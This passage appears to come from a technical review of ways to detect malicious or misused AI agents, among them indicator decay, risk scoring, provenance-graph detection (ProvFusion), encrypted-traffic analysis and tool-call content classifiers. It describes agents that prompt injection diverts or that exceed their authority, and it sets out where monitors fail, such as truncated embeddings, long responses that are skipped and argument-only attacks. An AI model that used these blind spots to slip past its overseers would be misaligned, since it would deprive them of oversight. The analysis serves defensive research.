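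Addresses need to expire faster, because a provider may reassign an attacker's old address to an innocent customer. For a compromised web server, Mokaddem and colleagues wanted a lifetime of seven days and a score that fell from 80 to 40 after 48 hours. They print a δ of 0.55, but with that value the score is still about 72 after 48 hours. Halving it by then requires a δ of about 1.8. An operator who copied the published value would keep blocking the address for longer than intended.

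The same paper tests the formula on phishing links, using 583,783 links and some 93 million sightings. The researchers set the lifetime at five days and simulated an intrusion-detection system that dropped links as their scores decayed. Nearly 60% of the removals were correct, and 40% were premature. The published δ for these links is 1.3, but the stated goal of halving the score after three days requires about 0.74, the same error as in the δ for addresses. If the simulation used 1.3, scores fell faster than intended, which may explain some of the premature removals.

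Lifetimes also vary between attackers. *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (Jakusz, 2025) compared indicators from three state-linked hacking groups. Domains used by APT10, a Chinese group, lasted 591 days on average, while the median domain of APT29, a Russian group, lasted 40. Jakusz adjusted MISP's formula for these differences, and the score of an 18-day-old APT29 domain fell from 64 to 3.25. That seems too low if half of the group's domains last 40 days or more. The samples were also small, with only 30 APT10 domains. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* recommends the simpler rule of keeping most addresses for about two weeks after the last sighting and domains perhaps a little longer.

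Because one sighting restores the full base score, a single report counts as much as a sudden surge of reports. CIRCL's planned improvements would instead add points for each sighting and lower the score when users report a false alarm.

These tests covered phishing links and conventional hacking groups, not AI agents. Indicators could still help if, for example, a prompt injection makes an agent send files to a server that attackers have used before, because the address in the network log may already be on a list. But an agent that exceeds its authority using only its employer's tools may contact nothing on any list. Attackers whose agents rely on freely available hacking tools, as in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, also leave few distinctive file hashes.

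### Risk scores that accumulate

Many attacks match no known indicator and produce only weak alerts, such as a login at an odd hour or a larger upload than usual. In alert correlation, a security team groups alerts that concern the same user, machine or agent and occur close together in time. The team can then add up points for each alert to give the group a risk score. For example, an agent might collect 20 points for using a new tool, 25 for opening a customer database and 30 for a large upload. If the team investigates at 60 points, the combined score of 75 would prompt an investigation, although no single event would.

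As with likelihood ratios in payment fraud, adding points counts the same evidence more than once if the alerts overlap. Agents also accumulate more points from false alerts than people do, because they take more actions. Suppose a rule wrongly fires on one in 1,000 ordinary actions and adds 20 points each time. A person who takes 200 actions a day gains 20 points about once every five days. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day gains about 400 points daily without doing anything wrong. The team could limit how many points one rule can add in a day, or compare the agent with other agents that do the same job.

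Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software, uses entity risk scoring to combine many signals into one cumulative score for each user or other entity. The company prepared a workshop on attacks by AI agents for its .conf26 conference, scheduled for September 2026. Sharad's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* describes the plan. Participants start with raw agent telemetry, including tool calls, the resources the agent accessed and the order of its steps. They build a profile of normal behaviour and look for unusual tools, unexpected resources, changes in pace and departures from the agent's usual role. At the end, Splunk's behavioural-analytics product detects a simulated attack.

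Sharad compares agents to insiders, because they hold valid credentials and can do harm without breaking in. Login records identify the agent and permission records show what it could do, but neither shows whether anyone expected it to act as it did. Sharad also warns that judging agents by human habits could cause many false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation could hide real anomalies.

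The workshop is a vendor's demonstration, and Sharad announced before the conference that the product would catch the attack. He gives no recall or false-positive rate, and does not explain how the product weighs the signals or say whether its risk score contributed to the detection. Unlike the MISP tests, the exercise used agent telemetry, but it shows only that the product could catch one attack Splunk had prepared.

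### The arithmetic of voting

A team can also count yes-or-no votes from its detectors. Suppose three detectors each have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that their errors are independent both among malicious cases and among benign ones.

If at least two of the three detectors must agree, the probability of flagging a malicious case is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is 0.896. The first term is the probability that exactly two detectors catch it, and the second is the probability that all three do. For a benign case, the probability of a flag is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0003.

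| Votes required | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Compared with a single detector, requiring two votes raises recall from 80% to about 90% and cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 30.

If the three detectors always err together, however, the vote has the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate as any one of them. Even a small overlap in their errors removes much of the benefit. Suppose one benign case in 1,000, perhaps a software update, triggers all three detectors, and their other false alarms are independent. Each detector still has a 1% false-positive rate, but the two-vote rule has a rate of about 0.12%, four times what it would be if all false alarms were independent. Adding a detector that uses different evidence therefore helps more than adding one that uses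 the same evidence.

### Three views of a provenance graph

In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to get different evidence from a single stream, the operating-system events on one machine. Their system, ProvFusion, appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

ProvFusion starts with a provenance graph, which records how processes, files and network connections affected one another. If a browser saves a file, and the file then runs as a program that contacts an outside server, the graph contains nodes for the browser, the file, the new process and the connection. Edges between them record events such as "write", "execute" and "connect".

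Earlier detectors usually scored either the nodes or the edges. Node-based detectors often flag harmless novelty, such as a file with an unfamiliar path after a software update. Edge-based detectors can miss a compromised process that does ordinary things, such as reading files. When Yang and colleagues compared one detector of each kind on the same attacks, they found no malicious node that both detectors scored highly, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence overlap little.

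ProvFusion scores every node in three ways, which the researchers call views:

- The attribute view uses the text attached to a node, such as a file path or command line. Software converts the text into a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the most similar benign examples. An unfamiliar path or command receives a high score.
- The structure view removes the text and keeps only the types of nodes and events. The researchers train a neural network to fill in node types that they have hidden, so that it learns common patterns of connections. A node receives a high score if the pattern around it has few close matches in the benign data.
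- The causality view restores the text and uses a neural network to predict which events should link each pair of nodes. If the network expects a process to read a file but the process executes it, the prediction error is large. Each node receives the largest error among its edges.

The researchers train all of this on benign activity, so ProvFusion is a form of anomaly detection.

### From raw scores to a verdict

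The raw scores use different scales. In an attack through the Firefox browser on an Android device, one malicious node scored 3.14 for attributes, 0.10 for structure and 1.56 for causality. Adding these scores would give the attribute view the most influence simply because its numbers are larger.

Percentile normalisation replaces each raw score with its rank, from 0 to 1, among benign scores from a separate validation day. The node's text and interactions both ranked 1.00, so they were as unusual as almost anything in the benign data. The pattern around the node was common, with a rank of 0.30.

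ProvFusion passes the three ranks to seven simple detectors. Three use one view each, two combine the two highest ranks, and two combine all three. In each pair that combines ranks, one detector adds them and the other gives more weight to the higher ones. Each detector fires if its result is at least as high as the highest result for any benign node on the validation day, and ProvFusion flags a node that receives four or more votes. The Firefox node received five. The structure detector did not fire, and neither did the detector that adds all three ranks, because the low structure rank brought the sum down to 2.30.

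The seven detectors are not independent, because they all reuse the same three numbers. A node with two very high ranks will often trigger two single-view detectors and both two-view detectors, which is enough to flag it. The vote therefore works much like a rule that two views must agree.

The results for individual detectors support this reading. Across six test sets, the detector that adds the two highest ranks flagged 153 malicious nodes on its own and raised 85 false alarms. The full vote flagged 149 and raised 37. Of the 48 false alarms the vote removed, 39 came from one test set. This detector comes close to being adequate alone, although Yang and colleagues conclude that no single detector is adequate.

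### Results on the DARPA exercises

The test data come from exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 2018 and 2019. Red teams, people who attack a system to test it, broke into machines while ordinary activity continued. Six test sets come from the Transparent Computing programme. They cover two exercises (E3 and E5) on each of three recording systems: CADETS on FreeBSD, THEIA on Linux and CLEARSCOPE on Android. Three more come from Windows machines in a separate programme, OpTC.

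Yang and colleagues compared ProvFusion with six earlier detectors and with a naive combination that adds the scores of MAGIC, a node-based detector, and Velox, an edge-based one. Each cell in the table gives the number of malicious nodes flagged and then the number of false alarms. For OpTC, the number of malicious nodes is a minimum based on how many MAGIC found.

| Test set | Malicious nodes | ProvFusion | Velox | MAGIC | MAGIC + Velox |
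|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-E3 | 68 | 24 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 22 / 16,500 | 17 / 173 |
| THEIA-E3 | 129 | 91 / 2 | 21 / 117 | 20 / 97,300 | 16 / 44 |
| CLEARSCOPE-E3 | 49 | 6 / 7 | 3 / 623 | 42 / 8,400 | 1 / 150 |
| CADETS-E5 | 123 | 7 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 28 / 245,300 | 7 / 810 |
| THEIA-E5 | 69 | 11 / 2 | 2 / 63 | 61 / 737,300 | 2 / 306 |
| CLEARSCOPE-E5 | 53 | 10 / 16 | 8 / 13 | 7 / 8,300 | 6 / 58 |
| OpTC H051 | 104 or more | 16 / 30 | 2 / 4 | 104 / 106,000 | 5 / 254 |
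| OpTC H201 | 2,480 or more | 3 / 5 | 1 / 9 | 2,480 / 594,000 | 10 / 1,170 |
| OpTC H501 | 433 or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 7 | 433 / 510,000 | 3 / 7,930 |

ProvFusion's main advantage is precision. On the six Transparent Computing sets, 80% of the nodes it flagged were malicious (149 of 186), compared with about 5% for Velox and about 3% for the naive combination. MAGIC found 180 malicious nodes, more than ProvFusion, but raised about 1.1 million false alarms. Orthrus, another edge-based detector, raised only 53 false alarms but found just 17 malicious nodes.

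ProvFusion's recall is much weaker. It flagged 30% of the malicious nodes in the Transparent Computing sets, and only 16% if THEIA-E3 is left out. On the OpTC machine H201, it flagged three of at least 2,480 malicious nodes.

Yang and colleagues also report that ProvFusion detected 16 of the 17 attacks, counting an attack as detected if ProvFusion flagged at least one of its nodes. This is a reasonable measure for an alarm system because one correct alert can start an investigation, but the investigators must then find the rest of the attack themselves.

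In the attack that ProvFusion missed, one malicious node had ranks of 0.983, 0.984 and 0.988. Yang and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower threshold could have caught it. A lower threshold might also have raised many more false alarms, because the test set contains about 151,000 benign nodes, and about 3,000 of them (2%) could be expected to rank above 0.98 in any one view.

The labels affect the results too. Before training, the researchers found 21 malicious nodes that the existing labels had missed, and added them after checking DARPA's reports and the logs. Five of ProvFusion's six correct detections on CLEARSCOPE-E3 depend on these additions. With the original labels, its correct detections on the Transparent Computing sets fall from 149 to 134 and its false alarms rise from 37 to 52, but it still performs better overall than the earlier detectors.

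### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers repeated the tests, removing one view at a time (ablation). The totals below cover the six Transparent Computing sets.

| Views used | Malicious nodes flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 149 | 37 |
| Without attributes | 138 | 341 |
| Without structure | 102 | 54 |
| Without causality | 48 | 1,040 |

Causality contributes most to ProvFusion's recall. Without it, the system found one malicious node on THEIA-E3 instead of 91. The apparent effect on false alarms is less general, because most of them came from one dataset, CLEARSCOPE-E3, which accounted for 983 of the 1,040 false alarms without causality and 288 of the 341 without attributes.

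Removing groups of detectors from ProvFusion shows that agreement between two views is important for limiting false alarms. Removing the two detectors that use the highest pair of ranks raised false alarms from 37 to 1,717, although ProvFusion also found 195 malicious nodes instead of 149. Removing the three single-view detectors barely changed the totals, but ProvFusion missed one more attack.

The normalisation method also made a large difference. ProvFusion detected 13 of the 14 Transparent Computing attacks with percentile ranks, eight with min-max scaling and five with z-scores. Min-max scaling sets the lowest benign score to 0 and the highest to 1, so one extreme benign score can squeeze all the others towards zero. In one case, this reduced a score at the 98th percentile to 0.2. Z-scores measure distance from the average in standard deviations. Some exceeded 1,000, which raised thresholds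 so far that real attacks no longer reached them.

Percentile ranks avoid these problems because an extreme value only takes the top rank, however large it is. But ranks discard the size of the difference, so a node scoring just above the highest benign score and a node scoring 100 times higher both receive 1.00.

The researchers also tried other ways of combining the three ranks in place of the vote. The strongest alternative was a weighted sum, for which they tried 7,999 sets of weights and kept the best result for each test set. This comparison favours the weighted sum, since an operator could not choose weights by testing them on attacks that haven't happened yet. The vote still performed about as well overall, though it caught 13 of the 14 attacks and the best weights caught all of them. The best argument for voting is probably that it removes the need to find the right weights for each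 machine.

Other settings still need careful tuning. On THEIA-E3, halving the size of the neural network's internal representation reduced the number of malicious nodes found from 91 to 13, and adding a third layer to the network had the same effect. The validation day contains only benign activity, so an operator can use it to see which settings cause false alarms but not which ones catch attacks.

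### Errors by attack and the cost of investigation

The conference's programme committee accepted the paper for its clear gains and low computing requirements, but in its published review the committee asked for a breakdown of false positives and false negatives by attack campaign. Of the 149 malicious nodes that ProvFusion found, 91 were in the THEIA-E3 test set, which contains three attacks. ProvFusion detected all three, but the totals alone don't show whether it found most of the nodes in each attack, or nearly all of them in one attack and a single node in each of the others.

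A breakdown might also clear up an inconsistency in the comparison. The paper reports that FLASH, an earlier node-based detector, detected all four attacks in CLEARSCOPE-E5, but the paper's node counts for the same test set show that it found no malicious nodes.

Even correct alerts take work to interpret. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of suspicious nodes from a system such as ProvFusion does not show the order of events or the causal links between them. They cite an industry survey in which the effort of interpreting results was a key obstacle to adopting provenance-based detection. Their own system, ANCHOR, joins suspicious events into sequences and uses a language model to reconstruct the attack. It also gives the model examples of normal activity on the same machines. Without such examples, an earlier system had described routine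 monitoring programs as reconnaissance.

Yang and colleagues offer a more favourable example. For the Firefox attack, they took the six malicious nodes that ProvFusion flagged and added each node's immediate neighbours. The resulting graph showed the browser opening files and then sending data three times, which matched DARPA's account of three attempts to steal data. However, the researchers started from only the six correct alerts, while an analyst would also have had seven false alarms from the same test set and would not have known which alerts were correct.

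ProvFusion's published tests involve conventional intrusions, not AI agents. Its method could apply to a machine that runs agents, because agents also start processes, open files and make connections. But a coding agent may create unfamiliar files and run new scripts in its normal work, so a harmless task could rank high for both attributes and causality, which is often enough to trigger an alert. Training on records from machines where agents already work might reduce these false alarms if the agents' tasks stay similar from week to week. ProvFusion also examines one machine at a time and discards the order of events. If an agent reads a confidential file and later uploads a copy through a cloud service it uses every day, each step may look normal, and the graph does not show which came first.

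## Network traffic alone: what encrypted flows reveal about an agent

A company's network team can record an agent's traffic without installing anything on the machine where the agent runs. *ANT* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tests how much encrypted traffic reveals about an agent's work, and whether it is enough to separate malicious runs from benign ones.

### What encryption leaves visible

Computers send data in packets. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, direction or time of arrival. The sender's and receiver's addresses usually remain visible too. Li and colleagues hid these addresses from the detectors, which might otherwise have memorised the servers that each task used.

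Packet sizes can reveal the length of the text inside. Many model providers stream a response as the model generates it. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that if each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper can find the token's length by subtracting the packet's fixed overhead. This gives only the combined length when a packet carries several tokens.

Bursts, which are unbroken series of packets in one direction, can also reveal what an agent is doing. When an agent reads a long file and passes it to the model, the outgoing burst is large. A long pause may mean that a slow tool is running. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used burst features alone to identify which of ten models had produced a response. Accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 95.7% using all 168 of the paper's features.

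Claude Code's web searches and page fetches produce different network traffic. The model provider runs the search, so the local traffic is mostly the usual exchange with that provider. To fetch a page, the agent's own machine looks up the website's address and downloads the content, which adds flows to other servers. An agent that ran its own searches would produce a different pattern.

### How ANT pairs traffic with logs

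The ANT dataset contains 276,417 flows from 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, or about 89 flows per run. Each flow includes the packets in both directions of a connection. Li and colleagues used three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code) in five agent-model combinations.

Seventeen benign tasks, all based on public benchmarks, cover four scenarios: working on code and data, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, and operating applications such as a shopping site or a calendar. The fifth scenario, cybersecurity misuse, has three tasks: writing code for known attack techniques, trying to escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), and attacking a website deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training.

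Each run had its own isolated network environment, so packets from different runs did not mix. One program recorded the packets while the system logged model calls, tool calls and results using the same clock. The researchers then split the packets wherever the log showed a new step beginning, and a language model used the log to describe each step. In one attack on the vulnerable website, the agent explored the application, listed the addresses where the application accepted requests, and then tried SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into a website's input. This produced 40,049 labelled segments of traffic across the runs. The detectors received the traffic but not the logs.

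### The test on malicious runs

Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods on 189 benign and 20 malicious runs. Five classify individual flows and combine the results into a verdict on the run. The other eight treat the run's packets as one sequence. They come from research on website fingerprinting, where the goal is to identify which site someone is visiting over an encrypted connection.

All 13 methods had an accuracy of at least 90%, but a program that labelled every run benign would score 90.4%. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs: the five flow-based ones and two fingerprinting methods, AWF and Var-CNN. The table compares some of the methods with labelling everything benign.

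| Method | What it classifies | Malicious runs flagged (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything benign | – | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | Packet sequence | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | Single flows | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| YaTC | Single flows | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| NetMamba | Single flows | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion | Single flows | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| TrafficFormer | Single flows | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
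| Deep Fingerprinting | Packet sequence | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

Tik-Tok, a fingerprinting method that uses packet timing as well as direction, had the highest accuracy, 98.1%. It misclassified four runs, one fewer than Deep Fingerprinting, which uses direction alone. That difference is too small to show that timing helps.

### Why web attacks were easier to detect

Four of the flow-based methods (YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer) detected nearly all the attacks on the vulnerable website, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape the sandbox.

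A web attack has to cross the network to reach its target, so scans and injection attempts leave distinctive flows. In the other two tasks, the evidence of harm is in the code and its purpose. The model sends the code in an encrypted response and the agent runs it locally, so the traffic looks much like that of ordinary programming.

Classifying a run by majority vote among its flows, as NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer did, can make this worse. If a sandbox-escape run had ten suspicious-looking flows and 30 ordinary exchanges with the model provider, the vote would label the run benign.

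A method that reads the packets as one sequence can use patterns that span flows. Li and colleagues suggest that sandbox escapes and malicious coding differ from normal coding mainly in repeated attempts to bypass security, extra model calls and changes of strategy. Four fingerprinting methods, including Tik-Tok, did relatively well on all three malicious tasks.

However, AWF also processes packets in sequence, and it had the lowest recall. It uses only the first 3,000 packets, while Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok use 5,000. Even 5,000 packets are probably a small part of many runs, because the average run produced about 33 megabytes of traffic, or more than 20,000 packets at the usual maximum size. The more successful methods may therefore have learned how each task typically begins, which would help them much less with a new kind of attack.

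### How far the results can be trusted

The recall figures are imprecise because the test included only 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of them, a recall of 85% with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. YaTC caught five, and its interval is about 9% to 49%. The results for individual tasks are based on even fewer runs. The test set probably contained about six web attacks, since four methods caught nearly all of them and nothing else, and each flagged only five or six runs.

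The dataset has 416 malicious runs, so cross-validation could have given a better test without more data. In cross-validation, researchers train the model several times and hold out a different part of the data each time, until every run has been in a test set.

The lack of false alarms in 189 benign runs also doesn't rule out a false-positive rate high enough to matter in practice. A detector with a true rate of 1.6% would have about a 5% chance of the same result, yet it would raise about 16 false alarms a day at a company with 1,000 benign runs daily. Malicious runs are likely to be much rarer in a normal company than in this test, where they made up one in ten runs, and that would lower precision further.

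A more serious problem is that the training and test sets share tasks. Li and colleagues split the runs at random within each task, so the detectors trained on examples of all three malicious tasks. The 3,114 runs also cover only 659 distinct problems, nearly five runs each, and the published procedure does not keep runs of the same problem in the same set. A detector could do well by recognising tasks or problems it saw in training, and only a test on new tasks would rule this out.

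None of the 17 benign tasks involves security testing, so a detector could learn to flag any scan or injection attempt, including those a website's owner has authorised.

All three malicious tasks also begin with a harmful request from the user, so the results provide little evidence about agents that a prompt injection has diverted or that exceed their authority while trying to help.

### Recognising the kind of work

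Li and colleagues also tested how well the methods could identify which of the five scenarios a run belonged to. NetMamba was the most accurate at 72.7%, and the weakest method reached 43.1%. Always guessing the most common scenario would give about 34%, so the traffic carries information about the type of work. NetMamba's result also shows that a method can recognise types of work well while missing most malicious runs.

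The methods most often confused general questions with scientific evidence. Across all methods, 35.1% of the predictions for evidence runs were "general questions", and 22.8% of those for general-question runs were "evidence". In both scenarios, the agent searches for information, reasons about it and writes an answer. Exchanges with the model provider also make up a similar share of the traffic, at 57% and 59%.

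Retraining the eight fingerprinting methods on model calls alone raised their average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Removing only the model calls lowered it by 4.3 points, though the methods still scored between 39% and 63%.

Less data gave better results, and one likely reason is that these methods read only a limited number of packets. A large software download can use up much of that limit, and removing it lets the method read more of the agent's exchanges with the model. A network team could often make the same separation using the provider's addresses.

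Identifying single steps was harder. The researchers sorted the steps into 47 groups, such as searching, fetching a page or writing code, and the eight fingerprinting methods identified the right group 36% to 46% of the time. Always guessing "search" would be right 25% of the time. The ten largest groups contained 72% of the test segments but accounted for at least 91% of each method's correct predictions.

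Even searches and page fetches were sometimes confused, with 37 of 204 page fetches classified as searches in one set of predictions. Some of these errors may come from the labels, which a clustering algorithm produced by sorting 3,295 different step descriptions into the 47 groups. The groups overlapped considerably, scoring about 0.16 on a standard measure of separation where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones.

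### When the agents change how they work together

Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working on ten categories of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Unlike the ANT test, theirs used only tasks that were absent from the training data. Their classifier still identified the category with about 85% balanced accuracy (the average recall across categories), compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one team member, it scored 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

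In some teams a central planner coordinated the work, and in others the agents communicated directly. When the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The categories of work were the same, but the timing and size of the exchanges differed. A company could cause a similar drop by updating its agent software. The ANT tests do not measure this effect, because their random split mixes the five agent configurations.

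These experiments used one small model on a local server, with packets captured on that same machine. On a real network, other traffic and delays would probably make the task harder.

### Recognising the agent itself

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which agent a person was using. Their system, AgentPrint, examines traffic between a user's browser and GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised with instructions and tools. They collected 7,311 traces of conversations with 50 popular GPTs.

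AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 equal time windows and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each window. A neural network then learns each agent's typical pattern from these counts. For example, an image-generating agent may send a short text description, pause, and then trigger a large transfer when the image is ready.

The system achieved an average F1 score of 0.866 across the 50 agents when it used all the network flows during a conversation, including those to third-party sites, and 0.824 when it used only the flows between the user and ChatGPT. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The system recognised agents with distinctive tools most easily, and often mistook agents that mainly returned text for one another.

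The task was made easier because the prompts were written to trigger each agent's special functions, and short, text-only replies were discarded. Real users may ask a specialised agent something that any chatbot could answer. In a more realistic test that included agents outside the list of 50, the F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But these other agents produced only 428 traces, about 6% of the total. More than 750,000 GPTs existed in October 2024, so a real network could contain many more unfamiliar agents, which would create more chances to mistake one for an agent on the list.

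AgentPrint's scores are not directly comparable with ANT's because the two studies classify different things. An agent's tools shape its traffic fairly consistently, but the same tools can serve a benign or a malicious purpose. A company could use a system like AgentPrint to find employees using an unapproved agent, but if an approved agent started doing something harmful with its usual tools, its fingerprint might hardly change. The method would also miss the agent's own connections to outside services, because OpenAI's servers run the GPTs' tools.

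### The privacy cost

Encrypted traffic can reveal some of users' private content, although Li and colleagues present traffic analysis as a way to audit agents without inspecting that content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of a conversation from packet sizes and timing, which an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could record. *NetEcho* describes an attempt to recover the conversation itself. A company that stores detailed packet records to audit its agents may therefore also be storing clues to what its employees discussed with them.

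Long-term records can reveal more than a single conversation can. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to infer users' occupations from the set of agents they used. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the correct occupational group was among the system's top three predictions 73.9% of the time. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%.

The AgentPrint paper also reports 69.1% top-three accuracy in guessing the occupations of 49 real people. The researchers asked these people which agents they would use at work and simulated the errors AgentPrint would make in identifying those agents, but did not record their traffic. The 69.1% is only slightly better than always guessing managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers, which would have been right 67% of the time because 33 of the 49 participants were in those three groups. The system's first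 guess is better evidence of a privacy risk, because it was correct for 46% of participants, while always guessing "manager" would have been correct for 27%.

A single visit to some agents may expose sensitive information about the user. The same researchers had a language model assess 12,432 GPTs from their names and descriptions. The model classified 110 as directly revealing something about the user's health through use alone, and 25 as revealing their political orientation. An insurer might use such information to discriminate against someone, and a criminal might use it to write a convincing phishing message about their medical treatment.

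Providers can make traffic harder to analyse by padding packets to standard sizes, sending tokens in batches or adding dummy packets. These defences use more bandwidth or delay the response. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that hiding only one feature, such as packet size, leaves the others exposed. Stronger protection would also make it harder for an employer to monitor agents, because the employer's detector relies on the same patterns as an eavesdropper.

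## Tool-call records: metadata, content and the danger of memorised tasks

Encryption hides an agent's tool calls from network monitoring, but the organisation that runs the agent can log them in full, including the arguments and responses. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that detectors did poorly without the text of those arguments and responses. It also found that a detector can score well on a test by recognising the tasks instead of the attacks.

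### Turning a run into numbers

Zavrak's detector examines calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool's provider runs a server that publishes the tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The agent's software sends requests in a fixed format and receives structured responses. Because every tool uses the same format, a single gateway between the agent and its tools can log all the calls without access to the model's reasoning.

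Each run becomes a graph in which every tool call is a node. One type of edge joins consecutive calls. Another, the data-flow edge, joins two calls if text from the earlier call's response appears in the later call's arguments. The agent that reads venue.txt, checks the venue online and messages Dana produces a graph with three nodes. If the file begins with "Riverside Hall" and the agent searches for "Riverside Hall opening hours", a data-flow edge joins the file read to the search.

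The matching rule is crude. It looks for the first 50 characters of the response, or for any word longer than four characters among its first five, and it skips responses of over 1,000 characters. So if an agent read a long customer file and emailed it to a stranger, the rule would record no data-flow edge between the two calls.

Zavrak describes each node in two ways:

- The metadata consist of the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. The hash changes when the arguments change but does not show what they say.
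- The content features are sentence embeddings. A small language model converts a text into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each node has one embedding for its arguments and another for the response.

The embedding covers only the first 512 characters of each text, so an instruction hidden further down a web page would not affect it.

A graph neural network then mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, in two rounds. It averages the results across all nodes and also takes their maximum, and its final layers turn these into a score for the run. Zavrak tried three such networks (GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT), which weigh the neighbours differently, and a simpler network that skips the mixing. Boosted trees, a random forest (which averages many separately built trees) and two linear classifiers received the averages and maxima of the raw embeddings,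 without edge information. Comparing all these classifiers shows whether the graph adds anything to the text.

### Results on RAS-Eval

The main test used RAS-Eval (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built from 80 tasks such as checking a calendar or querying a database. In its attacks, the test software replaces a tool's arguments, response or both. Zavrak used 605 benign runs and 3,797 attacked ones, and put all runs of a task into the same set (training, validation or testing) so that no test task appeared in training.

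GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata alone and 0.917 with content. The attacks mostly changed the content of arguments and responses, not which tools the agent used, so the metadata held little evidence of them. The 0.640 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three repetitions. The paper also attributes the 0.640 to GAT in one place, but GAT scored 0.891 with content, so the improvement is large either way.

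An operator using OpenTelemetry's default settings would have even less data than Zavrak's metadata detector, which had the response length and a hash of the arguments.

The table gives results with content features. Recall and false-positive rate are for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
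| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| GCN | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| Network without a graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GAT | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |

The graph contributed little. GraphSAGE did only slightly better than the network without a graph, and boosted trees did better than both without using the edges at all. (The paper's F1 scores exaggerate the trees' lead, 0.958 against 0.731. The published recall and false-positive rates suggest that Zavrak used a different F1 formula for each, and that GraphSAGE would score about 0.86 by the trees' formula.)

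Even the boosted trees would raise about 71 false alarms a day at a company with 1,000 benign runs daily. They also classify a run only after it has finished, so they could help an investigator but not block a harmful call.

Zavrak concludes that metadata are insufficient for any classifier, but the paper reports no metadata score for boosted trees, which performed best on content. That score would be useful because trees can single out an exact hash value, and RAS-Eval reuses the same malicious content for each tool.

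### How a detector memorises tasks

When Zavrak split the runs at random instead, so that the training and test sets shared tasks as in the ANT traffic study, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898. The runs, features and type of network were the same. GAT's score when it used content rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

RAS-Eval's design helps explain the jump. Fu and colleagues wrote two attacks for each tool and combined them in every possible way, so a task that uses *n* tools can have up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attack variants. That is three variants for one tool, 15 for two and 63 for three. The number of benign runs hardly changes with the number of tools, because eight models each attempted each task once. A run of a three-tool task is therefore far more likely to be an attack than a run of a one-tool task. A detector that has seen a task in training can recognise it by its tools and guess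 the label from how often that task was attacked.

Keeping training and test tasks separate prevents the detector from learning the attack rate of each test task. But tasks with several tools have more attacked runs in both sets, so the detector can still use the number of tools as a clue.

The same attack text may also appear in both the training and test sets, because RAS-Eval has only 58 attack templates, two for each of 29 tools, and inserts the same content whenever a task uses a given tool. Two calendar tasks, one in each set, could contain identical malicious text, so some of the 0.975 could come from recognising attacks seen in training. A stricter test would split the data by template as well as by task.

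### Altered inputs and altered outputs

Zavrak broke down GraphSAGE's recall by what the attack had changed.

| What the attack changed | Test runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

According to Zavrak, recall rises with the number of altered channels because each gives the detector another chance to detect an anomaly. The difference between the first two rows is too small to support this on its own, since the figures come from one repetition and the second row covers only 77 runs. The low recall for altered arguments is clearer. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the meaning of the text, so its embedding barely changes. The detector also had few examples to learn from, because only about 7% of the attacks in RAS-Eval change the arguments alone.

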